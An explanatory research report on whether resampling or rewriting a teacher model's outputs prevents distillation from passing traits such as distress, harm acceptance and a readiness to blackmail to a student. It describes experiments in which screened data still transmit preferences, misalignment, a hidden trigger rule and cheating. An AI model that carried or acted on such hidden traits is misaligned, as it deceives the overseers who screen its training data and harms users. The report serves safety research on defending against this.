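# Can resampling or rewriting a teacher model's outputs stop a student model from inheriting its traits?

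## How a student model inherits traits, and four ways to change its training data

Knowledge distillation means training one language model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, wrote. Developers use it to pass on skills, such as solving mathematics or programming problems. In experiments, students have also picked up behaviors nobody meant to teach them, including a teacher's expressions of distress, its readiness to blackmail someone in a staged scenario, and its habit of denying politically awkward facts. Such a disposition is a trait if it appears across many different prompts. Trait transfer is an increase in the student's trait caused by training on the teacher's answers.

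Filtering, the obvious remedy, removes answers that show the trait, but it often fails. Two stronger remedies keep the question and change the answer. A developer can ask the teacher again until it gives an answer without the trait, or have a different model reword the answer or write a new one. In July 2026 the researcher Arthur Conmy, who had just reproduced trait transfer and the failure of filtering on openly available models, listed both remedies as open follow-up questions. Researchers have tested using a different model far more than asking the teacher again.

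### Training on a teacher's answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining sets these probabilities using a very large body of text. The next step is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects prompts with example responses and trains the model to predict each response token by token. In distillation, the example responses are the teacher's rollouts. A rollout is one complete response sampled from a model, including any reasoning.

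Take $N$ prompts $x_i$, each with a teacher response $y_i$. Training adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of the response and $y_{i,<t}$ is everything before it. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the same loss for whole responses, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A token adds about 0.7 to the loss if the student gave it probability 0.5, and about 4.6 if the student gave it probability 0.01, so training corrects the student most on the teacher's tokens that the student gave a low probability.

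The inner sum runs over the response only, so the student sees the prompt as context but does not learn to produce it. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, treats the tools' output the same way, keeping it as context for later tokens but excluding it from the loss. Within the response, the loss weights every token equally and does not distinguish a correct line of code from a complaint about having to write it.

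In a second form of distillation, the student matches the teacher's whole probability distribution over next tokens. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that this form needs access to the teacher's internals, while training on generated text works even if the developer can reach the teacher only through a paid interface. Resampling and rewriting act on the text, so they belong to the text-based form.

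### Why developers do it

Developers train student models on a teacher's outputs mostly because it is cheap and works well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared two ways of making a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reason better. One was large-scale reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the attempts that score well. The other was plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the outputs of the much larger R1. The model trained on R1's outputs did significantly better on every benchmark in the comparison.

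The practice has since become routine. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a set of open-source models with up to 375 billion parameters, took its SFT data mainly from two other developers' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. *Marathoner* (2026) had Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks in three agent programs, then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 40,820 successful rollouts. Rollouts were selected only for task success, so a successful one would have been kept even if Kimi K3 had shown an unpleasant attitude in it.

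Some inherited behaviour is easy to spot. For example, some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude, and Nathan Lambert's *How distillation is used today* attributes this to SFT on Claude's outputs. Lambert also reports that SFT datasets have reached about a million prompts, and that good prompts are now often the hardest part to get. Developers therefore have a reason to dislike any remedy that discards prompts.

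Safety researchers are also interested in distillation as a way to avoid passing on bad traits. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* proposes training a weaker, trusted model on rollouts from a capable model that its developers suspect of bad dispositions. The developers can choose which prompts the capable model answers and screen its outputs, so they might transfer its ability without its dispositions. This depends on the screening being good enough, or on the dispositions not transferring through rollouts that pass it.

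### How much of a finished model's behaviour comes from SFT

The effects of SFT matter much in practice only if they survive later training. The best evidence that they do, at least for one developer, is Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research note from June 2026. The team applied SFT, using Gemini's own data mixture, to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. It then compared them with the production versions, which had also been through the remaining training stages, including RL.

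The tests were varied:

- ODCV, a published benchmark of agents that break constraints to reach an outcome.
- Single-prompt dilemmas adapted from the auditing tool Petri, with one score for choosing wrongly and another for noticing that the situation was a test.
- Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, and unsafe answers to harmful ones.
- A programming task that the model could cheat on, where it had to speed up an algorithm against a timing script it was not allowed to edit.
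- 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio, on which automatic raters looked for a list of behaviours.

The SFT-only models and the production models scored about the same throughout. The team had expected otherwise, and it now regards SFT as a high-leverage place to intervene. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, list the result under Google DeepMind's work with the Gemini teams to change production models.

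The post does not extend its claim to other model families. It says the claim may stop holding for future versions of Gemini, and that many of the raters' hits on user prompts are probably false positives. One reader suggested that Google's safety RL may be weak, in which case the similarity would reflect Google's RL and be little evidence about SFT in general. Another asked how the models score after pretraining alone. The second question matters more for inheritance, because the comparison shows that the later stages add little on these tests, but not how much comes from pretraining and how much from SFT. Google DeepMind's companion post, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, partly answers it. With the same pretrained Gemini 3 Flash and the same prompts, changing only who wrote the SFT answers changed two of the three traits studied.

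### Four changes to one training example

Suppose a user asks for help with a short Python function that should return the second-largest number in a list but returns 7 for the list 3, 7, 7. The teacher explains that the function sorts the list and takes the second-to-last item, so a repeated maximum counts twice. Then it writes, "I have stared at this for far too long and I am no good at it." Finally, it correctly advises the user to turn the list into a set before sorting. A judge, meaning a model or rule that decides whether a rollout shows the trait, flags the quoted sentence as despair. The developer has four options, all of which change the training pairs and leave the loss unchanged.

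*Deletion* removes the rollout together with its prompt, so the student trains on neither the despairing sentence nor a calm answer to the same request. How it responds to a user with a broken function then depends on the rest of the data. This kind of filtering is common. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models, describes screening SFT responses by topic and for signs of the wrong model identity. Several studies of trait transfer take their prompts from that project.

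*Resampling* keeps the prompt and draws new rollouts from the same teacher until one passes the judge. The third rollout might read, "Turn the list into a set first. The duplicate 7 disappears and the function returns 3." A new rollout changes the wording and may also change the content, for example by proposing a loop instead of a set.

Developers already use this procedure, a form of rejection sampling, to collect correct answers. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a model draws eight responses to each prompt, an automatic check keeps the first one that passes, and training continues with the ordinary SFT loss. The smaller of the two models produced a passing response for only 1,940 of 6,000 prompts. The other two thirds dropped out of the dataset, so resampling with a limit on the number of draws has the same effect as deletion when every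 draw fails.

In *paraphrasing*, a model, usually not the teacher, rewords the response but keeps its content. A faithful paraphrase of the flagged answer would therefore keep the despair too, as in "I've been at this for ages and I'm hopeless." The developer must either tell the rewriter to leave that sentence out or paraphrase answers that already look clean, hoping to break up whatever in their wording carries the trait.

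Tang and Yen (2026) used rewriting in *Imprinting*. They trained two copies of one teacher toward opposite dispositions, one to accept a risk of harm to people for the sake of an operational goal and one to avoid it. Both copies and the unmodified teacher answered science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety. A second model then reworded every answer, with instructions to preserve the line containing the final result. Because rewording can introduce mistakes, Tang and Yen checked the answers again and kept only the questions for which all three teachers' reworded answers were still correct.

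*Replacement* discards the teacher's response and has a different model answer the prompt without access to that response. The new model may recommend the set or a loop, or respond with a question about what the function should return for a one-element list.

| | Prompt | Content | Wording | Author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | gone | gone | gone | none |
| Resampling | same | may change | new | the teacher |
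| Paraphrasing | same | same | new | a rewriter, working from the teacher's text |
| Replacement | same | may change | new | a different model |

Papers use these names inconsistently. Tang and Yen call paraphrasing "rewriting", while other authors use that word for replacement. A result about one method is not evidence about the other. A paraphrase keeps the teacher's choice of what to say and in what order, while a replacement keeps nothing from the teacher.

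Resampling removes the least of the teacher's influence, because the teacher still writes every word the student trains on. Redwood Research gives two reasons to doubt that screening out recognisably bad outputs is enough. Some bad rollouts may be too subtle for any screen to catch, and even a set of rollouts with nothing bad in it may contain enough information about the teacher to make the student resemble it. Anthropic has shown an extreme case, called subliminal learning, in which a liking for owls passed from teacher to student through lists of numbers.

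### What would count as success

Even if the judge finds no despair in the training data, the student must also show less of the trait on separate tests. To measure distress, for example, Google DeepMind repeatedly tells the model that its answer is wrong, and an automatic rater scores the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.

The best available baseline for judging how far the trait should fall is a second student with the same starting weights, prompts and training procedure, whose teacher lacks the trait. This is better than using the student's own behaviour before training, because SFT on anyone's answers changes a model. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) builds such a control, a matched teacher that generates data by the same protocol without the step that induces the trait. Tang and Yen use the unmodified teacher as their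 control, and give all their students identical sets of questions with correct answers only.

One of their students was Qwen2.5-7B, and they measured its harm avoidance, the share of test scenarios with a risk to people in which the model turns down the harmful option. The student avoided harm in 45.6% of scenarios after training on the unmodified teacher's answers, and in 31.0% after training on the harm-accepting teacher's answers. Any of the four changes, applied to the harm-accepting teacher's data, would fully succeed if it raised harm avoidance from 31.0% to 45.6%. A rise to about 38% would close half of the gap.

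The student must also keep the abilities that distillation was meant to teach it. The same two students answered 54.8% and 57.9% of held-out questions correctly, and an intervention that greatly lowered those scores would have defeated the purpose. Measuring ability also matters because an incapable model can look well behaved. Olmo did not blackmail anyone in Google DeepMind's version of the blackmail test, but the team thinks it probably wasn't capable enough, because its reasoning almost never included the possibility of blackmail.

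## What in a clean-looking response can carry a trait

A student can pick up a trait from answers that a judge has approved. Google DeepMind lists seven possible reasons. Three lie outside the answers, in the choice of prompts or in what the student learned during pretraining. The rest lie in the answers, which may contain faint forms of the trait, clues to the character of the assistant that wrote them, or token choices unrelated to the trait. The team's blackmail experiments suggest that the student may also learn a harmless-looking habit that brings the trait with it. Resampling, paraphrasing and replacement preserve different parts of an answer, so which of them could stop the trait depends on which part carries it.

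### Mild forms that the judge misses

A judge flags a response only if the trait shows strongly enough to cross the judge's threshold. It may flag "I am no good at this" but pass "Sorry, I keep tripping over this one." A student trained on hundreds of sentences like the second may show the trait more strongly than any of them when a test puts it under enough pressure.

The best support comes from phantom transfer, an experiment by Draganov and colleagues that *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends. A system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) tells the teacher to favour something, such as the United Kingdom. The teacher then answers ordinary instructions. A rule-based filter and a judge remove answers that refer to the target. The judge is told what the target is and instructed to flag even subtle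 signs of it. Students still acquire the preference, sometimes even when they come from a different model family than the teacher. Researchers who re-examined the data found faint traces of the preference, which language models and people could often spot by reading.

A judge that sees one rollout at a time is poorly suited to catching traces like these, because a preference for British examples is detectable across a thousand answers but not from a single example set in London.

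If mild expressions of a mood can pass it to the student, resampling helps only to the extent that the judge detects them. It replaces a flagged answer with one that scores below the threshold, which may still express the same mood more mildly. A faithful paraphrase also keeps the mood. Using a calm model's answers instead removes it, but only on the prompts the developer picks, and a developer who replaces only the flagged answers leaves all the mild ones in place.

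### Habits that bring the trait with them

The judge may also be checking for the wrong behavior. Google DeepMind interprets its blackmail results to mean that Gemini blackmails because it readily role-plays, and that a student that learns to role-play inherits the blackmail too. A dialogue between a wizard and an innkeeper contains no blackmail for a judge to flag. In the team's tests, replacing the answers to role-play prompts with answers from another source removed the blackmail, while deleting those prompts had almost no effect.

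*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) provides independent evidence that related traits transfer together. It measures how data from a teacher with one trait changes a student's preference for every other trait on a list. In the resulting matrix of teacher traits against student traits, related traits cluster. Some students came to prefer something similar, but not identical, to the teacher's favourite. The shifts were broad and shared early in training and became more specific later. The teachers wrote text with no semantic link to any of the traits, so the clusters reflect how the model stores traits and do not show that role-play in particular leads to blackmail.

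Resampling should fail against a carrier like this, because the teacher role-plays on the next draw too and the judge passes it again. Paraphrasing should also fail, since a reworded role-play is still a role-play. Replacement should work, even on a small set of prompts, if the new author lacks the habit and the developer knows which habit matters. The second condition is hard to meet, because nobody would infer role-play from the definition of blackmail.

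### Inference to a character

A student may also learn what sort of assistant would write all these answers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Inferring the persona helps a model predict the speaker's next words, which the training loss rewards. The persona selection model, a hypothesis by Marks and colleagues, builds on this idea. As *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarizes it, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many people, fictional characters and AIs, and later training selects and refines one of them as the Assistant. Under this hypothesis, fine-tuning shifts the model toward whichever persona best explains the fine-tuning data.

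An idealised version shows why filtering would achieve so little. Let $A$ be a despairing assistant and $B$ a calm one, and let $D$ be the $N$ training pairs of prompts $x_i$ and answers $y_i$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,A)}{P(y_i\mid x_i,B)}$$

Suppose each answer is 1% more likely to come from $A$. No judge could flag any single answer, yet 1,000 of them together multiply the odds in favour of $A$ by $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. Deleting 50 of them still leaves a factor of about 12,700. This calculation is only an illustration, since real training resembles it loosely and answers from one model are not independent evidence.

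Google DeepMind distinguishes two versions of the idea. In the first, the student learns from data about the model's identity that it is Gemini, then adopts whatever its pretraining text associated with Gemini. Only the second depends on the teacher's ordinary answers, because in that version the student infers the persona from the fine-tuning answers alone.

The experimental support is mostly indirect. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers reading a model's internal activations detect emotion in text as well in pretrained-only models as in fine-tuned ones. This suggests that the raw material for an emotional character exists before any SFT, but a model that can recognise despair won't necessarily express it. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) trained models to show a persona on questions about one topic and measured how often it appeared on others. Under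 full-model fine-tuning, the rates on the trained topic and on other topics were often linearly related after a standard transformation of the percentages. But those training answers displayed the persona openly, so the result concerns how a persona spreads once the student has it and is weak evidence about screened data. Google DeepMind also has evidence against the simplest form of the hypothesis. The three Gemini traits it studied responded differently to the same changes in data, which a single "Gemini-ness" variable would not explain.

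Under the persona account, resampling leaves the evidence about the author's character in place. The effect of paraphrasing depends on whether the teacher's tone or its choice of content reveals that character. Replacing every answer changes the author, so the student should infer the new author's character, including its faults. Replacing 5% of the answers should barely matter under this account, but it could matter under the related-habit account, because the answers to a few hundred prompts could carry a habit.

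### Number lists that carry a love of owls

One candidate is a signal with no connection to the trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) gave a model a system prompt saying that it loved owls and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. A typical prompt supplied five three-digit numbers and asked for up to ten more, with nothing else in the reply. The team discarded every reply that broke the format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal in many phrasings, this student named owls far more often than it had before training. For comparison, the team trained a control student on lists from the model without the owl prompt.

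The effect extended beyond owls and numbers. A teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code wrote step-by-step reasoning for mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked aligned. Students trained on it still became misaligned. Neither language-model classifiers nor the researchers, who read many examples by hand, could reliably detect the traits in the data.

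Whether a trait transferred depended heavily on the student's starting point. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that fits this pattern. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The reason is easiest to see with squared error. Let both models start at parameters $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's trait be a small change $\Delta$, so that the teacher sits at $\theta_0+\Delta$. Write $f(\theta,x)$ for a model's output on prompt $x$ and $J(x)$ for the matrix of derivatives of $f$ with respect to the parameters at $\theta_0$. The teacher's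 output then differs from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta$, and a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the student's parameters by

$$\delta=\eta\,J(x)^{\top}J(x)\,\Delta,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \Delta^{\top}\delta=\eta\,\lVert J(x)\Delta\rVert^{2}\ge 0$$

For any $x$, including a list of numbers, the student's change $\delta$ never points away from the teacher's change $\Delta$. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because the student's derivatives are then different and its output differs from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the trait. The theorem also constrains only the direction of $\delta$, not its size. If the trait hardly changes the teacher's number lists, $J(x)\Delta$ is tiny, and so is $\delta$.

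Later work suggests that subliminal learning does not strictly require shared initial weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) paired small models that differed in initial weights, pretraining data, size or architecture, and counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student. With identical models, this happened in 97% of runs, and the median gain among those runs was 35.3 percentage points. With different initial weights and a different order of pretraining data, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points. With different architectures, it happened in 14% of runs, with a median gain of 2.5 points. Because transfer between unrelated models is usually so weak, Google DeepMind still has reason to argue that subliminal learning does not explain its own results, in which traits passed from Gemini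 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3 Flash although the two models did not share initial weights.

### Where in the text the signal sits

An early explanation was that a language model's output layer ties unrelated tokens together. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* pointed out that a model has far more tokens than dimensions in which to represent them, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers. On this account, a teacher that prefers owls writes those numbers slightly more often, and a student that learns to do the same develops a stronger preference for owls.

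Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found transfer even without such entangled numbers and traced the signal to divergence tokens. These occur where teachers with different favourite animals, given the same text, would choose different next tokens, and they make up roughly 5 to 18% of positions. In the example of the faulty Python function, a despairing teacher and a cheerful one would write nearly the same code and differ perhaps in whether a sentence opens with "So" or "Then". Schrodi and colleagues found that the preference still transferred when they computed the training loss only on divergence tokens, but transferred little or not at all when they computed it on all the other tokens.

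The effect also proved fragile. Paraphrasing the prompts mostly eliminated it, as did mixing data from a Qwen teacher and a Gemma teacher that shared the same favourite.

Order and context may matter less than this suggests. Tang and colleagues took the frequencies of the first numbers in a biased teacher's lists and built new lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. The random lists kept 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5 to 36% in OLMo models. Earlier studies of instruction-tuned models had found that similar scrambling removed most of the transfer. So in at least some models, an excess of certain tokens is enough to carry a trait.

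### Copying a steering vector

None of this explains how a fondness for certain numbers turns into a fondness for owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an answer. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers which, when added to a model's internal activations while it runs, shifts its behaviour toward a trait. They obtained one from the teacher by averaging the difference that the system prompt makes:

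$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[h(s_{\text{trait}},x)-h(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the model's activation on a system prompt $s$ followed by a user prompt $x$. A second vector, $v_{\text{student}}$, is the average difference in activation between the fine-tuned student and the untrained model, both under the neutral system prompt. During training, the student's vector turned toward the teacher's. Students of a neutral teacher showed almost no such alignment.

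Blank and colleagues then tested whether each vector was sufficient and necessary for the trait. When they removed the teacher's system prompt and instead added $v_{\text{teacher}}$ to its activations, a student trained on the resulting numbers acquired the trait. When they kept the system prompt but removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the activations, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Adding $v_{\text{student}}$ to a model that had not been fine-tuned also produced the trait. Undoing the student's change along that direction removed more than half, but not all, of the trait-related behaviour.

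The account also predicts which traits will pass. Across 16 animals, students generally picked up the ones whose vectors steered the model best, with a rank correlation of 0.75. None of the four animals whose vectors did not steer the model at all transferred. A steering vector changes a model's output partly in ways related to the vector's meaning and partly in ways specific to that model. A filter for owls removes the part related to meaning. A student can recover the vector from what is left if it has the same weights as the model, but mostly cannot if its weights differ.

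Other results conflict with parts of this. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that students of steered teachers imitate steering vectors but students of prompted teachers do not. Blank and colleagues also saw transfer with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that restricts how the weights can change, but not with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues show that whether full fine-tuning transfers a trait depends on the amount of data. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the most restrictive LoRA setting. With 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset many times had much less effect than adding new examples.

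If token choices carry the trait, resampling could even do slightly worse than deletion, because the student trains on more of the teacher's text.

### More than favourite animals

According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that favourite animals and trees are simple traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested harder ones. They fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to count letters in a string of words, had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions, and removed everything that mentioned counting or spelling. After training on what remained, a student with the same base model improved from 27.3% to 44.1% accuracy at counting letters. It reached 59.8% when the researchers trained only the attention layers of both teacher and student. A control student that learned from the unmodified model's answers to the same prompts scored 26.6%, and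 a student from another model family did not improve.

This result is closer to a developer's situation than the number lists are, because it used plain SFT on natural-language answers. The paper's other demonstrations used either the teacher's probabilities or millions of number lists. In one, the teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. The student explained 38% of the variance when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for 32 candidate tokens at each position, and none when it trained on the text alone. In another, the teacher had a hidden rule to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. The student learned the rule from text alone, but this took 4.5 million number lists, and the student followed the rule on at most 17% of such prompts. Students of a teacher that cheated at chess attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games,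 compared with 10.9% for the base model, but they also had access to the teacher's probabilities.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested the steering-vector account on their tasks. A vector optimised directly for letter counting reached 48.8% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to zero on texts with more than ten occurrences of the letter, which were outside the training range, while the best student scored 11.1% on them. A single vector does not seem to capture everything a student can learn.

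### Closing one outlet

Banning the tokens that carry a trait may lead the teacher to overuse others. Kim and Choi (2026) tested such bans in *A balloon effect*, on teachers whose system prompts gave them a favourite animal or an emotion. They banned the character that the teacher overused most at a given position, such as an 8 as the second digit, then generated the lists again and looked for another overused character. A new one appeared in 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, and in none of the 24 runs with neutral prompts. When they banned all digits, a teacher prompted to love snails wrote "Snail" repeatedly. When they banned the name, it wrote "snai", and when they banned "sna", it wrote "snill" and "snoo".

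Unlike the prompted teachers, teachers that had acquired the trait through fine-tuning did not overuse any characters in their lists. When digits were banned, the name appeared in their outputs too, but banning the first fragment of the name stopped this. Traits in real models mostly come from training, so the balloon comparison may fit those models less well than it fits prompted teachers.

Kim and Choi compared students of a raven-loving and a snail-loving teacher. They resampled whole answers until the two teachers' lists had the same average first digit, which erased the most readable difference between them. Transfer stayed at 104% of its original value. This is only an indirect test of the resampling a developer would use, because answers were selected by a digit statistic and not by a judge looking for the trait. Still, it shows that a visible difference can disappear from the data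 without any loss of transfer. Banning fourteen features did cut transfer, to 26%, although the two teachers' character frequencies still differed by 81% of the original amount. In these experiments, whether visible traces remained did not predict how much a student would absorb.

Selection itself can carry a trait. Feng and colleagues describe a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that generates no new text. A model with an owl-loving system prompt scores pairs of answers in an existing dataset, the researchers keep the pairs it scores highest, and a student trained on those pairs comes to like owls. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge's trait can reach a student through the judge's scores, though only for some combinations of student, text and trait. Both results come from training on preferences or rewards and may not carry over to SFT, but they suggest that a developer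 who resamples should care which model does the judging.

### What each signal predicts

The effects of resampling and rewriting are easiest to predict when token choices carry the trait. If the teacher and student share a base model, resampling the teacher's responses should leave transfer intact. Having a model with a different base rewrite them should break up most of the signal, and replacing them with that model's own responses should remove it. If the teacher and student don't share a base model, there is little of this signal to remove, and any trait that passes strongly is probably carried by something else.

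The entries below are predictions, which are tested in the sections that follow. The predictions assume that the rewriter or the new author lacks the trait.

| Carrier of the trait | Resampling | Paraphrasing | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild forms | Partial effect, limited by what the judge can see | Little effect, unless the rewriter tones the answer down | Strong effect, but only if it covers the unflagged mild answers too |
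| Related habits | Little effect, because the judge passes the habit | Little effect, because the habit is part of the content | Strong effect even on a few prompts, if they are the right ones |
| Inferred character | Little effect, because the author is the same | Partial effect: the tone goes and the choices stay | Strong effect if most answers change, weak if few do |
| Token choices, shared base model | No effect, or slightly worse than deletion | Strong effect if the rewriter has another base model | Strong effect if the new author has another base model |

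## What resampling does to the training data

Resampling is simple enough that a developer can calculate much of its effect on the data before training a student. The basic results come from research on controlled text generation. The comparison with deletion, the argument about training gradients and the worked numbers are this report's own calculations, not published findings.

### The procedure

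The developer sets a maximum number of attempts, $K$, and treats each prompt $x$ as follows:

1. Draw a rollout $y$ from the teacher.
2. Have the judge read $x$ and $y$.
3. If $y$ passes, store the pair and move to the next prompt.
4. If $y$ fails, discard it and draw again, up to $K$ draws in all.
5. If all $K$ rollouts fail, apply a fallback.

When every rollout for a prompt fails, the developer's fallback determines which method they are using for that prompt. Dropping the prompt amounts to deletion, and asking a different model amounts to replacement. Keeping the failed rollout that shows the trait least still leaves the trait in the data.

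The fallback applies when all $K$ attempts fail, which happens with probability $(1-Z(x))^K$, where $Z(x)$ is the chance that a single rollout for $x$ passes. With eight attempts, this almost never happens at a pass rate of 95%, but it happens on about a quarter of prompts at a pass rate of 16%.

### How far the data move from the teacher

Write $p(y\mid x)$ for the teacher's probability of giving response $y$, and suppose the judge always gives the same verdict on the same response. A passing response $y$ enters the dataset on attempt $k$ if the first $k-1$ rollouts fail and the next one is $y$. Adding up over all attempts gives the distribution of accepted responses:

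$$q(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1-Z(x)\bigr)^{k-1}p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}\quad\text{if } y \text{ passes, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The expected number of attempts is $1/Z(x)$. A cap on attempts changes how many prompts receive a response, but not the distribution of the responses that pass.

Resampling thus makes every passing response more likely by the same factor, $1/Z(x)$. If the teacher was three times as likely to give one passing answer as another, it still is after resampling. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses a target distribution with this property to train models to prove theorems. It removes the incorrect answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct ones, so that rare but valid proofs survive. When a developer resamples to remove a trait, passing answers that carry the trait also keep their probabilities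 relative to other passing answers.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, in units called nats, and is zero if the distributions are identical. For resampling it takes one line:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{y\text{ passes}}q(y\mid x)\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}=\sum_{y\text{ passes}}q(y\mid x)\log\frac{1}{Z(x)}=-\log Z(x)$$

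Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) derive the same relation in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. They also point out that, of all distributions that produce only responses that pass the judge, $q$ is the closest to the original teacher model.

In Conmy's *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026), the judge flagged about 5% of rollouts for distress. If 5% fail on every prompt, the resampled data diverge from the teacher by $-\log 0.95$, or about 0.05 nats. In one run in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026), a keyword filter had an 84% rejection rate. At that rate, the same calculation gives a divergence of about 1.8 nats, and each accepted response takes just over six attempts on average.

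Failure rates usually vary between prompts, which raises the average divergence. A request for a poem might never produce despair, while a bug that remains after five attempted fixes might produce it half the time. Because $-\log Z$ rises more steeply as $Z$ falls, prompts with high failure rates raise the average more than prompts with low failure rates reduce it. If a tenth of prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail, the overall failure rate is still 5%, but the average divergence is 0.07 nats. If one prompt in twenty fails 99% of the time and the rest never fail, the average divergence is 0.23 nats.

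The agent data look uneven in this way. Dang and colleagues drew 400 rollouts for 60 prompts, and in the run with 84% rejections, only 22 prompts had any rollouts left. If every prompt had failed at the same rate and the rollouts had been spread evenly, about 41 prompts would have had some left. In the other two runs, 52 and 38 prompts had rollouts left, compared with nearly 60 and about 55 under the same assumptions.

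The divergence measures distance from a teacher that has the trait, so a small divergence does not limit what the student learns. At 0.05 nats, the student trains on almost the same data as before. Slight differences also add up over many responses, as in the earlier comparison of a despairing and a calm assistant.

The same accumulation helps a faint trait survive screening. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* trained students on screened lists from teachers that each favoured one of 16 animals. The teacher's animal gained more than every alternative for only 2 of the 16 animals with 1,000 examples, but for 14 with 40,000. The number of different examples mattered even when the researchers held the total at 60,000 training rows, so repetition does not explain the gain.

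A developer who wants a larger change could tell the teacher to stay calm before resampling. Kim and colleagues use this kind of prompting to raise the acceptance rate, and they treat any resulting departure from $q$ as a drawback. The departure might help remove a trait, since the prompt may also change mild expressions of it that the judge would have passed. Conmy's open questions include a related idea, training on answers that Gemma gives when told not to be depressed.

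### The difference between resampling and deletion

Suppose the developer draws one rollout per prompt and deletes the failures. A prompt then survives with probability $Z(x)$, and its surviving response has the same distribution $q(y\mid x)$ as under resampling. Let $\mu(x)$ be the share of prompt $x$ in the original dataset and $\bar Z$ the overall pass rate. The two methods produce these mixtures of prompts and responses:

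$$r(x,y)=\mu(x)\,q(y\mid x)\quad\text{(resampling)},\qquad d(x,y)=\mu(x)\,\frac{Z(x)}{\bar Z}\,q(y\mid x)\quad\text{(deletion)}$$

Deletion gives less weight to prompts on which the teacher often shows the trait, and resampling restores their original weight. If every prompt fails equally often, the mixtures are identical and deletion merely leaves a smaller dataset. The divergence between them follows directly:

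$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,d)=\sum_x\mu(x)\log\frac{\bar Z}{Z(x)}=\underbrace{\sum_x\mu(x)\bigl(-\log Z(x)\bigr)}_{\text{average divergence from the teacher}}-\;\bigl(-\log\bar Z\bigr)$$

Uneven failure rates raise the average by exactly this amount. The table shows it for three datasets in which about 5% of rollouts fail overall.

| Which prompts fail | Resampled data, distance from the teacher | Resampled data, distance from deleted data | Share of hard prompts before and after deletion |
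|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts, 5% of the time | 0.05 nats | 0 | no separate group |
| A tenth of prompts, half the time | 0.07 nats | 0.02 nats | 10% falls to 5.3% |
| A twentieth of prompts, 99% of the time | 0.23 nats | 0.18 nats | 5% falls to 0.05% |

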